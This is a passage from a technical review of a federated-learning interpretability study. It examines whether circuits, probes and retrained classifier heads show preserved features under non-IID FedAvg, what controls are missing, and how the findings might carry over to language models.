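More rounds could also have helped. With one class per client, the overlap between local and global circuits in the first version rose early and then declined. In the revised version it levelled off, at about 0.55 under the most severe skew. But the table of circuits for each class comes only from round 100. The first version followed circuits through every round and found that many repeatedly failed and recovered, which a single measurement at the end can't detect.

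The larger networks had at least twice as many channels, which made it easier for different classes to use separate ones. CIFAR-10 photographs may also require more shared features, such as edges and textures, than handwritten digits do. Both are plausible reasons for less interference, but neither version tests them.

Pruning seems a less likely explanation. The first version reported that sparser networks were more stable, with three of six circuits having failed by the end at 95% zeros and only one at 99.5%. If that trend extended to unpruned networks, the dense control should have shown the most damage, but its probe and transfer results resembled those of the sparse network. This comparison is only suggestive, because nobody has applied the first version's mask test to the dense networks.

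No experiment changes one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so it is unclear which one reversed the conclusion. Answering part of this question would not require new training, because Haseeb and colleagues have released their trained networks and the circuits they found. Applying the clients' masks to the matching global models would show whether the original test still finds a collapse.

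## Whether the circuits and features found after averaging are really there

The revised version reports working circuits even for classes that the network never recognises. However, Haseeb and colleagues scored each circuit only on images of its own class, so a masked network that labels every image "cat" scores 100%, the same as a perfect cat detector.

### Circuits that always give the same answer

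Such a network is easy to make. With every channel switched off, the classification head's output depends only on its fixed offsets, so it gives the same answer for every image. If the offset for "cat" is the largest, an empty circuit is 100% sufficient for cats. If it isn't, adding a few channels that respond to nearly every photograph and raise the cat score would be enough.

The search may have encouraged this. Haseeb and colleagues don't say whether they searched for the cat circuit using only photographs of cats. If they did, "cat" was always the right answer, and nothing in the search favoured a circuit that rejects dogs. Their public code should show which photographs they used, but the scores already suggest that they used only cats. On CIFAR-10, ResNet10's ten circuits each labelled between 97.5% and 100% of images from their own class correctly, while a new linear classifier on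 the complete network's features was only 49.4% accurate across all classes. A network this weak can't tell cats from dogs almost perfectly, so its circuits probably get such high scores by strongly favouring one answer.

The sizes of the circuits fit either explanation. The four classes that the complete ResNet10 recognised least often had the largest circuits, with 51 to 88 channels, compared with 23 to 44 for the other six. It may take many channels either to assemble a weak cat signal or to produce the answer "cat" from a head that is biased against it.

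Counting false positives would distinguish a circuit that detects a class from one that labels every image as that class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of each class. Suppose two circuits each label all 1,000 cat images as cats, so both have a sufficiency of 100%. The first also labels 300 of the 9,000 other images as cats, which still makes it a good detector, while the second labels all 9,000 as cats and is useless. Averaging the share of cats accepted and the share of other images rejected gives 98% for the first circuit and 50% for the second.

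Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks with two possible answers and requiring a loss of 0.15. If both answers are equally common, a circuit that ignores its input has a loss of at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

Studies also differ on what a circuit should explain. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance on a task. By that standard, a good circuit reproduces what the model does, so a circuit that recognises every cat misrepresents a network that recognises none. Tigges and colleagues describe circuits from early in training, when the model still does the task badly, as "generally not meaningful". Haseeb and colleagues claim instead that the network has an ability it doesn't use, which can be true only if the search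 for the circuit didn't create that ability.

### Searching as a form of training

Searching a network for a subnetwork that can do a task can create that ability. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes an algorithm that chooses which of a network's connections to keep, without changing their weights. In a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, it found a subnetwork that matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. The subnetwork couldn't have done this by always giving the same answer, because the test covered all of ImageNet's classes. Using labelled images to choose the connections was enough to produce a working classifier.

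The search for class circuits has much less freedom because it switches whole channels on or off, and the CNN has only 448 of them. But there are still about 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 41 channels, and labelled images guide the choice here too. In three of ResNet10's four blocks, a separate layer called a projection carries the block's input around the block to its output. The search could not switch these layers off, so a 66-channel circuit for deer also includes every projection in the network.

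### Removing a circuit

The CNN recognised no ships once the 36 channels in its ship circuit were removed. But Haseeb and colleagues don't report what happens when 36 random channels are removed, or how removing the ship circuit affects the other nine classes. If the CNN also stops recognising trucks and aeroplanes, those 36 channels are important for recognising photographs in general, and calling them a ship circuit is misleading.

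The CNN trained on Fashion-MNIST provides a partial check, because its circuits for sneakers and ankle boots both have 26 channels. Removing the sneaker circuit cut accuracy on sneakers from 87.0% to 0.1%. Removing the ankle boot circuit cut accuracy on ankle boots only from 98.5% to 85.8%, so losing 26 channels doesn't always ruin recognition.

Haseeb and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy on ankle boots to backup pathways. But a network that has lost those channels may instead label most images "ankle boot", which would preserve its accuracy on ankle boots even if it could no longer recognize them. The same could be true of birds, which in both the CNN and ResNet10 were the only CIFAR-10 class to keep a substantial part of its accuracy after removal. Testing this would require checking how the damaged networks classify images of other classes.

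Removing a channel by setting it to zero can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so accuracy may fall because of the unusual input rather than the loss of a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search can find different circuits in the same model depending on whether activations are replaced with zeros, averages or activations from another input.

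### How much overlap is a lot

Two circuits that each contain a random fraction p of a network's channels share p² of the channels and together cover 2p − p². Their expected IoU is therefore about

p²/(2p − p²) = p/(2 − p)

Two random sets of 41 channels out of 448 have an expected IoU of 0.05. The overlap of 0.45 between clients' circuits under the most severe skew is far higher, but random selection is a weak baseline because some channels detect edges or colours that every class needs. Suppose each circuit has 41 channels, of which 20 are general-purpose channels shared by every circuit in the network and 21 are random. Any two circuits then have an IoU of about 0.34, even if one is for cats and the other for trucks.

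The overlap between circuits for different classes is therefore a stricter baseline, but Haseeb and colleagues don't report it. An overlap of 0.45 between two clients' cat circuits would suggest that they share structure specific to cats if cat and truck circuits overlapped by only 0.10, but it would mostly reflect channels common to every class if cat and truck circuits overlapped by 0.40.

Overlap in the first version is even harder to judge. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 with three classes per client, but the first version doesn't list the sizes of these circuits. Random circuits would overlap by 0.6 if each contained three quarters of the channels, and by 0.9 if each contained 95%. The first version attributes the overlap to clients competing for the same neurons, but that explanation requires more overlap than random circuits of the same size would have.

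Overlap between clients' circuits and the global model's doesn't show that the global circuit does anything. Under the most severe skew, clients' circuits overlapped by 0.55 with the global model's but only by 0.45 with each other's. The same pattern can arise from just collecting the channels that clients share. Suppose three clients have circuits with channels {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Each pair shares one channel out of three, so the IoU is 0.33. The set of channels used by at least two clients is {1, 2, 3}, and its IoU with each client's circuit is 0.67.

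Weights behave similarly. If ten clients' weights vary equally and have a correlation of c with each other, each client's correlation with the average is

√((1 + 9c)/10)

For c = 0.45 this is 0.71. Correlation and IoU are different measures, so we can't use 0.71 as a prediction for the circuits. But it suggests that we should expect averaging alone to produce a rise at least as large as the one from 0.45 to 0.55, even if the global model has not inherited a working mechanism from any client.

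### Different circuits for one computation

Low overlap is no easier to interpret, because different circuits can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence. Given A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D. The researchers built the sequences from tokens (words or parts of words) at one of four frequency levels, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times in each model under each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

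The models appear to copy rare and common words by a similar mechanism, although the circuits found for them differed and those for rare words were larger. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency level also helped at the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections common to most frequency levels retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches at the same frequency level also returned different circuits, so low overlap alone does not show that the mechanisms differ.

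A test that finds no difference may be too weak, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two rules. The models learned to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given another. In six of these models, they first removed components to confirm that the rules relied on different parts of the network. Their method then detected the difference in both structure and function.

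Structure can also change over time while the computation stays the same. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through training on tasks such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads (components that copy information between words) took over the roles of others, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The declining overlap between a client's circuit and the global model's in the first version of the Haseeb study could be a change of this kind.

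The search that Haseeb and colleagues used seems more repeatable than the one in the Pythia study. A client's circuits overlapped by about 0.9 from one round to the next, even though changes in the network and variation in the search could both have lowered the overlap. However, every search started with all gates at the same value, so the searches may have kept finding the same one of several equally good circuits. Repeating the search on the same network from random gate values would show how many such circuits there are.

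How precisely a circuit is defined also affects how well it appears to work. In the Pythia study, keeping all outgoing connections of the chosen components, instead of only those the search selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The channel masks in the Haseeb study also keep every connection between the chosen channels, even those the circuit doesn't need. This matters less in pruned networks, which have few connections.

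### Probes and translations without a baseline

The linear probe avoids the problem with constant answers, because the test covers all ten classes equally and a classifier that always predicted "cat" would score 10%. But the probe is itself a trained classifier. For the CNN, it takes 4,096 inputs and has about 41,000 adjustable weights, and Haseeb and colleagues trained it on the full training set. Even random filters respond differently to a blue sky and a brown horse, so the probe could reach part of its accuracy without a trained backbone.

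The paper doesn't report a probe on an untrained backbone, and that baseline affects how much the features seem to have survived. On CIFAR-10, the probe scored 68.5% for the sparse CNN trained on IID data and 64.7% for the one trained on uneven data (α = 0.05). If an untrained CNN scored 10%, the CNN trained on uneven data would have kept 94% of the improvement from IID training. If it scored 50%, the figure would be 79%, and if it scored 60%, only 55%. Shuffling the labels, another common control for probes, wouldn't help, because no classifier can predict random labels for new photographs and any backbone would score about 10%.

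This objection applies less to retraining the existing head on 200 images, because 20 images per class provide little data for building a new classifier. With uneven data (α = 0.05), retraining raised the sparse CNN's accuracy from 43.1% to 53.3%. With IID data, it lowered the sparse CNN's accuracy from 68.3% to 65.9% and the dense CNN's from 74.2% to 62.7%. A general benefit of retraining therefore can't explain the gain with uneven data.

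The shared dictionary and SVCCA have a similar weakness, because both learn to translate one network's activations into another's. In a related method called model stitching, a trained connecting layer feeds the early part of one network into the later part of another. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and did the same with clustered random noise. A plausible reason this works is that the connecting layer only has to map each cluster, whatever produced it, to activations that the receiving network classifies as a particular class.

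Successful translation between the IID and non-IID networks is therefore weak evidence that they have the same features. It does show that the non-IID activations contain information about the class, because no translation could recover it otherwise. Unlike the probe, the translations didn't use class labels in training, which is an advantage. But they learned from the IID network's activations, which are organised largely by class.

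The SVCCA result for the CNN needs a further check because some of the jump from 12.7% to 66.3% could be overfitting. Haseeb and colleagues don't say which images they used to fit the translation, which had 2,048 components. If they fitted and scored it on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 2,048 columns of pure noise would account for about a fifth of the variation in the IID network's activations. ResNet10's rise from 11.6% to 50.3% is more trustworthy because its translation used only 128 components, and that many columns of noise would account for about 1%.

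### Reasons to take the measurements seriously

Networks with few connections are better suited to this kind of research. Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that a sparse language model uses to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Because a long list would dilute the average, they predicted that the model would fail on it. The complete model did fail, and so did dense models of similar ability. A mask that merely favours one answer would be unlikely to lead to such a prediction.

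Sparse training also makes individual weights easier to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%.

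They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text, because a rule under which the weight always matters would recover the whole effect without explaining anything. A circuit that always outputs "cat" has the same problem. By their strictest measure, they could explain 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

These results support the choice of sparse networks, but they can't show that the circuits in the Haseeb study are real. Even in the better sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. Averaging also makes the network denser. If ten clients each keep a different 0.5% of the weights, 5% of the weights in their average are nonzero.

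Another defence is that the measures agree despite having different weaknesses. Favouring one class can produce perfect sufficiency but not a good probe score. Training on many labels could inflate the probe score, but retraining the head used only 200 labels, and the translations used none. Separate errors would be unlikely to make all of these tests favour the same conclusion. But the agreement is mostly about the last layer's features, which the probe, the retrained head and the translations all use. None of them tests whether a small group of channels detects cats. The evidence that the features separate the classes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the circuits are intact.

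### Controls that would decide the matter

The missing controls are mostly cheap, because anyone who has the trained networks could run them without repeating the federated training. For the circuits, researchers could do the following:

- **Score each circuit on all ten classes.** A cat circuit should accept most cats and reject most dogs.
- **Run the same search on an untrained network.** If it finds equally accurate circuits there, high sufficiency says nothing about what the clients learned.
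- **Remove random channels.** For a circuit of 36 channels, this means removing many random sets with the same number of channels in each layer. Removing the real circuit should hurt its own class more than nearly all of these sets do, and should mostly spare the other classes.
- **Exchange masks between clients.** If one client's cat mask also works in another client's copy, their circuits may do the same job despite an overlap of 0.45.

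Existing software can partly check whether a circuit is really there. Blei Lab's *Circuitry* tests whether a circuit performs as well as the original model, whether removing it eliminates the ability, and whether it contains redundant connections. But the original model is the wrong reference for an ability that the global model doesn't use. If that ability is recognising cats, for example, a better reference would be a client's copy of the model that could recognise them before averaging.

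*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* proposes a statistical threshold to exclude "ghost" components, which seem important but fail when someone intervenes on them. Such a threshold matters when there are many candidates. If each of 448 irrelevant channels had a 5% chance of being included in a circuit, about 22 would be included, more than half the size of the average circuit in the CNN.

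The main control for the features is to repeat the probe, the dictionary and the SVCCA translation with an untrained backbone, fitting each on training images and scoring it on test images. Running the same tests on the clients' copies just before averaging and on the global model just after would measure the effect of averaging. If the copies of clients with many cats could distinguish cats from dogs at 80% and the global model's features did so at 78%, averaging would have preserved the information. But if the untrained backbone reached 75%, little of that information would have been learned in training.

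## Whether the damage lies in the last layer or deeper

Retraining the classification head, a single small layer, should recover most of the accuracy lost to label skew if the damage is mainly in the head, but only part of it if the backbone is damaged too. There are good theoretical reasons to suspect the head, but the reported benefit of retraining it varies widely between studies.

### Why uneven labels should affect the head first

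The head has one weight vector for each class. To score class c, it multiplies that class's vector w_c by the backbone's output z and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities p_c that sum to 1. When a client trains on an image whose correct class is y, one step with learning rate η makes these changes:

- w_y changes by +η(1 − p_y)z
- w_c changes by −η·p_c·z for every other class c

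A class missing from a client's data is never the correct answer, so every training image pushes that class's vector away from the image's features. Suppose a client has no ships. One of its frog photographs gives z = (1, 2), the head assigns "ship" a probability of 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.1. The ship vector then changes by (−0.03, −0.06). If a real ship would give z = (2, 1), its ship score falls by 0.12. If the backbone ends in a ReLU, its outputs are never negative, so a step like this can't raise any image's ship score.

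Averaging combines these pushes. If two of ten equally weighted clients have cat images and each raises the cat score of a photograph by 3, while the other eight each lower it by 2, the average change is (2 × 3 − 8 × 2)/10, or −1.

*MAP* (2024) warns that this makes the vectors of missing classes inaccurate and the clients' models hard to combine. Its remedy, restricted softmax, multiplies the push on missing classes by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 freezes their vectors and 1 is ordinary training. *SCALA* (2024) finds a similar bias against classes that are rare but not missing. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) reports that after local training, a client's copy of the model gets almost nothing right on missing classes but does better than the global model on the client's most common classes.

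The usual definition of label skew gives another reason to suspect the head. *CalFAT* (2022) assumes that only the class shares, p(y), differ between clients, while images of a given class follow the same distribution, p(x | y), everywhere. By Bayes' rule, client i's ideal score for class y on image x is

log p(x | y) + log pᵢ(y)

plus a term that is the same for every class. Only log pᵢ(y) depends on the client. A client with 4,100 ships and 800 frogs should therefore favour ships over frogs by ln(4,100/800), or 1.6, more than a client with equal numbers of each. In principle, all clients could use the same features and differ only in the offsets of their heads. For a missing class, log 0 is minus infinity, so local training can keep lowering its score indefinitely.

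But nothing confines the change to the head. The same error signal passes through the head into the backbone, and training adjusts both.

### Recalibrating only the classifier

*No Fear of Heterogeneity* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared clients' copies of a network layer by layer. Ten clients trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, divided among them with a Dirichlet α of 0.1. Training ran for 100 rounds, and each client made ten passes through its own data per round.

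The comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA calculates how similar a layer's outputs are for every pair of images, then measures how closely these similarities match between two networks. The score runs from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the score, so a low score can't be due to the networks having their neurons in a different order.

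Similarity between clients fell with depth and was lowest in the head. However, it was lower in every layer than with IID data, so the clients' backbones had diverged too. The comparison covers clients before averaging, and the layers where they differ are not necessarily the layers that averaging damages.

Luo and colleagues then looked at the lengths of the head's class vectors, because a longer vector tends to produce a higher score. Early in training, a client's longest vectors belonged to the classes it had the most examples of. By the end of training, the lengths were much more uneven than in networks trained on IID data.

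They tried to correct this bias both during and after federated training, with these results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68.6% | 58.6% | 52.3% |
| Class vectors scaled to equal length | 69.7% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Client heads kept close to the global head | 68.8% | 59.0% | 52.4% |
| Head retrained afterwards, 100 images per class | 72.1% | 63.6% | 55.7% |
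| Head retrained afterwards, all training images | 72.5% | 64.7% | 57.5% |

Constraining the head during training hardly helped. Luo and colleagues found that it made some other layers less similar across clients, so part of the divergence may have shifted to the backbone. Retraining the head afterwards helped at every level of skew, even with a fiftieth of the data.

A real server has no images to retrain on. In the paper's practical method, CCVR, each client sends the server the mean and covariance of its features for each class. The server combines these, draws artificial features from the matching normal distributions and retrains the head on them. At α = 0.1 this raised accuracy to 62.7%, achieving about two thirds of the gain from retraining on real images.

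The benefit varied greatly between datasets. On CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10, retraining on all the data raised accuracy from 60.2% to 73.5%. Two classes were well separated in a plot of the features, yet the original head mislabeled nearly every image of one class as the other. On CIFAR-100, retraining raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Luo and colleagues suggest that with 500 training images per class, the backbone never learned to separate the classes well.

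Retraining the head can also change which federated method looks best. MOON, which trains clients to keep their features close to the global model's, scored 49.9% at α = 0.05, below FedAvg. With retrained heads, MOON reached 58.1% and FedAvg 57.5%. Someone comparing only the accuracies before retraining would have concluded that MOON learned worse features.

Luo and colleagues call the classifier the primary reason for the loss of accuracy on non-IID data, but their figures for CIFAR-10 don't support this. As α falls from 0.5 to 0.05, making the data more skewed, FedAvg loses 16.3 points of accuracy, and it still loses 15.0 when the classifier is retrained on all the data. Retraining improves the network at every level of skew but removes only about 8% of this extra loss. Luo and colleagues are more cautious in their section on limitations, where they say that recalibration can't match the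 accuracy of IID training when the data are highly uneven, and that learning good features matters more.

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, by contrast, the sparse CNN lost 20.7 points with its own head over the same range of α, but only 2.8 with a linear probe.

### Where the layers start to diverge

The two studies may disagree because "the last layer" means different things in their networks. The network Luo and colleagues used has two small convolutional layers, then four fully connected layers, then the head. In both Haseeb networks, the head comes straight after the convolutional part.

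Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsov (2025), in *PLAYER-FL*, provide some evidence that clients diverge mainly in the later layers. They gave clients the same initial weights, trained them on different data and compared the resulting models with CKA. After one pass through the data, the early layers were still very similar but the later ones had diverged sharply, and this pattern persisted to the end of training. The loss was also far more sensitive to changes in the later layers.

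One method for deciding which layers the clients should share multiplies each weight by its gradient, squares the result and averages the squares over each layer. The product θ·g estimates how much the loss would change if the weight θ, with gradient g, became zero. The method then adds up the layer averages from the input onwards and looks for a jump. If three layers have averages of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.2, the running totals are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.22. The jump comes at the third layer, so the server would average the first two layers and each client would keep its own third layer.

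In most of their image classifiers and in a network for heart disease, the jump came two layers before the output. In a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, this was right after the last convolutional layer. In two small text classifiers, the jump came just before the last layer. If it also follows the last convolutional layer in the network Luo and colleagues used, label skew could have damaged all four fully connected layers, and retraining only the head would have left the damage in the layers before it. Retraining all the fully connected layers on frozen convolutional features would test this. The convolutional layers in that network were also unusually narrow, with 6 and 16 channels, which may instead explain its poor features.

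We can't tell from this method how much of the jump comes from uneven data, because all the clients had non-IID data. A head has relatively few weights, and they affect the scores directly, so we might expect a high average there even for clients with IID data. *Internal Cross-layer Gradients for Extending Homogeneity to Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) also found that similarity falls with depth, in ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Settings with more similar deep layers had higher accuracy, but that correlation doesn't show whether one caused the other.

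*FedBABU* (2021) avoids biasing the head by not training it during the federated rounds. Every client keeps the same random head, and the server averages only the backbone. Clients adapt the head to their own data afterwards. This works because a backbone can learn to produce features that suit a fixed random head.

Elhussein and colleagues compared twelve methods on seven datasets using the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. Their method had the best average rank, 2.6. FedBABU came second at 4.1, and FedAvg's average rank was 6.0. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, FedAvg scored 65.4, FedBABU 67.7 and their method 67.1, but these differences are smaller than the uncertainty of about 4 points in each score.

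These results favour sharing early layers but are weak evidence about whether averaging causes damage. The test used each client's own data, so a client whose data is mostly ships benefits from a head that favours ships. Local layers could therefore perform better even if averaging did no harm.

### Finetuning the head on 200 images

When Haseeb and colleagues retrained the global model's own head on 200 images, the sparse CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 53.3% at α = 0.05. The network trained on IID data reached 68.3%, and they interpret the remaining 15-point gap as a sign of damage to the backbone.

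The 68.3% and 53.3% aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from a head trained for 100 rounds on all the clients' data and the second from a head finetuned for about 65 small steps on 200 images. The same finetuning lowers the IID network to 65.9%, which reduces the gap to 12.6 points. In the dense control, it leaves the IID network at 62.7% and the non-IID network at 60.7%, a gap of only 2 points.

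The table gives the gap in accuracy between the IID and non-IID networks (α = 0.05), in percentage points:

| Network and data | Neither finetuned | Only the non-IID network finetuned | Both finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse CNN, CIFAR-10 | 25.2 | 15.0 | 12.6 |
| Dense CNN, CIFAR-10 | 24.3 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| Sparse ResNet10, CIFAR-10 | 25.5 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
| Sparse CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 14.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
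| Sparse ResNet10, Fashion-MNIST | 17.3 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

The fairer comparison changes little except in the dense network, where the 2-point gap is probably an underestimate. With only 200 images, the head may do equally badly on a good backbone and a slightly damaged one. The learning rate was also ten times the dense clients' rate, which may have made a good IID head worse.

The 12.6-point gap in the sparse CNN is probably too large, because such brief training may not have removed all the bias from the old head. Finetuning suggests that the sparse backbone was damaged more than the dense one, but the linear probes suggest the opposite, with gaps of about 4 points for the sparse backbone and 8 for the dense one. The probes are more reliable, even without an untrained baseline, because they used 250 times as much data. They indicate damage well below 15 points.

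The amount of data also matters in Luo and colleagues' results. Going from 100 images per class to the full training set gained 0.5 points at α = 0.5 but 1.9 points at α = 0.05. Features from more uneven training may therefore need more examples before a head can use them well, which would be a mild form of damage.

### Features squeezed into fewer directions

A new head can't separate two classes if the backbone gives them the same output. This could happen through dimensional collapse, in which a network's features vary along only a few of the available directions. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2022) reports that more uneven data across clients causes more severe collapse, both in the clients' models and in the global model.

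Researchers detect collapse by recording a layer's outputs for many images and calculating how much they vary in each direction. In a collapsed layer with 256 outputs, nearly all the variation might lie in just 20 directions. *CCFC++* (2024) made this measurement in federated clustering, which sorts data into groups. It found the same collapse in a randomly chosen client's copy of the model as in the global model, and argues that local training is the source. If so, the collapse happens before averaging, which passes it on to the global model.

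The softmax update suggests how label skew could cause this. If a client has only ships and frogs, then once its head gives the other classes almost no probability, the error signal to the backbone points along the difference between the ship and frog vectors. Training improves the features in that one direction, but the client's loss doesn't reward keeping cats apart from dogs.

However, collapse doesn't always destroy information that the head needs. A linear head can separate ten classes using only nine directions. It can also amplify a weak signal. Suppose cats give outputs near (5, 0.01) and dogs near (5, −0.01). A weight of 100 on the second output turns the difference of 0.02 into 2, which is enough to separate them if random variation in that output is much smaller than 0.01. A probe that trains for long enough can learn such a weight, but 65 steps of finetuning might not be enough.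 This may be one reason probes recover more accuracy than finetuning in the sparse networks.

The 2022 study also introduced FedDecorr, which counters collapse during local training and consistently improved accuracy over existing methods. This suggests that collapse lowers accuracy, but the gain might shrink if every network also got a new head. The Haseeb study doesn't report how many directions its features use, so we don't know whether its backbones collapsed.

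### When clients' images look different

There is more reason to expect damage to the backbone under domain skew, where clients have the same classes but different kinds of images for each class. For example, one client may have photographs of dogs and another may have sketches of them. Because p(x | y) differs between clients, different offsets in the head aren't enough. Fur texture helps identify a dog in a photograph but not in a sketch, so clients may pull the same filters towards different features.

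Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew*, tested this on PACS, which has seven classes in four styles. Each of 20 clients had images in one style. Besides running ordinary FedAvg, they grouped similar clients, trained a separate backbone for each group with FedAvg and joined the outputs of the four backbones into one feature vector. The server trained the new heads in the table on features that clients had mixed with class averages from the different groups before uploading.

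| Backbone and head | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg backbone and head | 64.4% | 49.9% | 69.4% | 50.6% | 58.5% |
| FedAvg backbone, new head | 70.7% | 44.7% | 71.8% | 64.5% | 62.9% |
| Separate backbones, new head | 69.5% | 45.8% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 67.0% |
| Separate backbones, federated head | 58.1% | 40.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% | 52.1% |

A new head on the FedAvg backbone gained 4.4 points, and separate backbones gained another 4.1. Nearly all of that second gain came from sketches, the style least like the others. With a new head, the shared backbone was about as good as the separate ones for photographs, art and cartoons.

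Four backbones also have more capacity than one, which might explain their benefit. To check this, Wu and colleagues assigned clients to the four groups at random. On PACS, random groups averaged 61.3%, less than groups matched by style, so the matching helped. On Office-Caltech-10, a set of object photographs from four sources, random groups did slightly better than matched ones (74.9% against 73.0%), so the benefit of separate backbones on that dataset may have little to do with protecting each domain's features.

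The last row of the table is good evidence that the head is fragile even when the backbones are intact. The separate backbones scored 52.1%, below plain FedAvg, when clients trained the head together in the usual federated way. Retraining the head on the server added 14.9 points without changing the features. Clients' class proportions could also differ in this experiment, so label skew may account for some of the head's failure.

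Repairing the head is most likely to work under label skew alone, because clients can in principle share the same features. Even then, each client needs several classes, because a client with only one class can reduce its error to almost nothing by raising that class's score for every image, without learning any useful features. Domain skew can damage the backbone more, especially when one client's images look very different from the rest.

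Hospitals can differ in their patients and their equipment. On skin-lesion images from four hospitals, Elhussein and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 43.3 for FedAvg and 53.1 for hospitals training alone. FedBABU, which adapts only the head, scored 49.1. Keeping the last two layers local gave 52.1, so even then sharing the convolutional layers brought no improvement over training alone.

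## Whether the findings hold for language models

The circuits, probes and retrained heads in the Haseeb study come from small image classifiers trained from scratch. Federated training of a language model usually starts from a pretrained model, and each client changes it only a little. Research on merging finetuned models suggests that starting from a pretrained model prevents much of the damage averaging can do. But no published study seems to have tracked a circuit in a language model through averaging.

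### What a pretrained start changes

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, write that the most important reason finetuned language models can share a region of low loss is that they start from the same pretrained model. Pretraining gives each hidden neuron a role, and finetuning mostly preserves those roles. The server therefore rarely needs to match neurons across the finetuned models before averaging them.

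A shared start also keeps the copies close together, which limits how much averaging can raise the loss. If d is the distance between two models' weights, the averaged model's loss exceeds the average of their losses by at most L·d²/8, where L is the maximum curvature of the loss. When this bound is small, averaging can't cause a sudden breakdown, but it can still dilute a skill that only one model has, because the bound holds for each loss function separately. For example, if one model is good at legal text and the other is bad at it, the average of their losses on legal text is already mediocre, and the averaged model can be just as mediocre.

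The last layer is less likely to be the problem in a language model than in an image classifier. It scores every token in a large vocabulary, and most clients' texts share the same common words. Training still pushes down the scores of tokens a client never uses, but each push is proportional to the probability the model gives that token. That probability was 0.3 in the earlier ship example. A pretrained model reading English might give a Chinese character a probability of 0.00001, which makes the push 30,000 times weaker. Finetuning also often leaves the last layer unchanged. The exception is a language model with a new classification head, like the BERT models in *Fuse to Forget*.

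Averaging can change what an attention head computes even when the copies being averaged all compute the same thing. An attention head multiplies query weights by key weights to determine how much one word draws on another. Doubling one set and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, so copies can have different weights but the same product. If one copy has a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 0.5, and another has these reversed, both products are 1. Averaging the copies makes each weight 1.25, and the product becomes about 1.56. Copies that have moved only slightly from a shared starting point are unlikely to differ this much.

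### Averaged weights and averaged activations

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a simple rule for what happens inside an average of two finetuned models. If the models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, and f_ℓ(θ) is the list of activations in layer ℓ, then for any mixing share α between 0 and 1

f_ℓ(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ α·f_ℓ(θ₁) + (1 − α)·f_ℓ(θ₂)

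Cross-task linearity means that, in every layer, the averaged model's activations are close to the average of its parent models' activations on the same input. Tests covered simple networks, ResNets, vision transformers and T5, a language model, mostly with parents finetuned on different tasks. The rule also extends to more than two models.

Suppose the pretrained model has a feature for legal citations that responds to a sentence with a strength of 1. Ten clients finetune the model. One of them, a law firm, raises the response to 4, and the other nine leave it at 1. The rule predicts a response of (4 + 9 × 1)/10, or 1.3, in the averaged model, so the feature keeps its pretrained strength and a tenth of what the law firm added. This is the dilution argument applied to activations, and it implies that a feature weakens without changing direction.

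Averaging doesn't follow this rule in general. When two networks have the same neurons in a different order, their average can output 0 even though both parents output 2. Zhou and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 followed the rule more closely the longer it was pretrained, and also when the tasks were similar. The length of finetuning mattered less than the length of pretraining.

They also ran an image up to the ninth block of two vision transformers finetuned on different tasks, averaged the activations and passed the result to the remaining layers of the pretrained model. Those layers could do both tasks with the averaged activations, but with activations from only one finetuned model, they could do only that model's task. So averaging two sets of activations can preserve what is specific to each.

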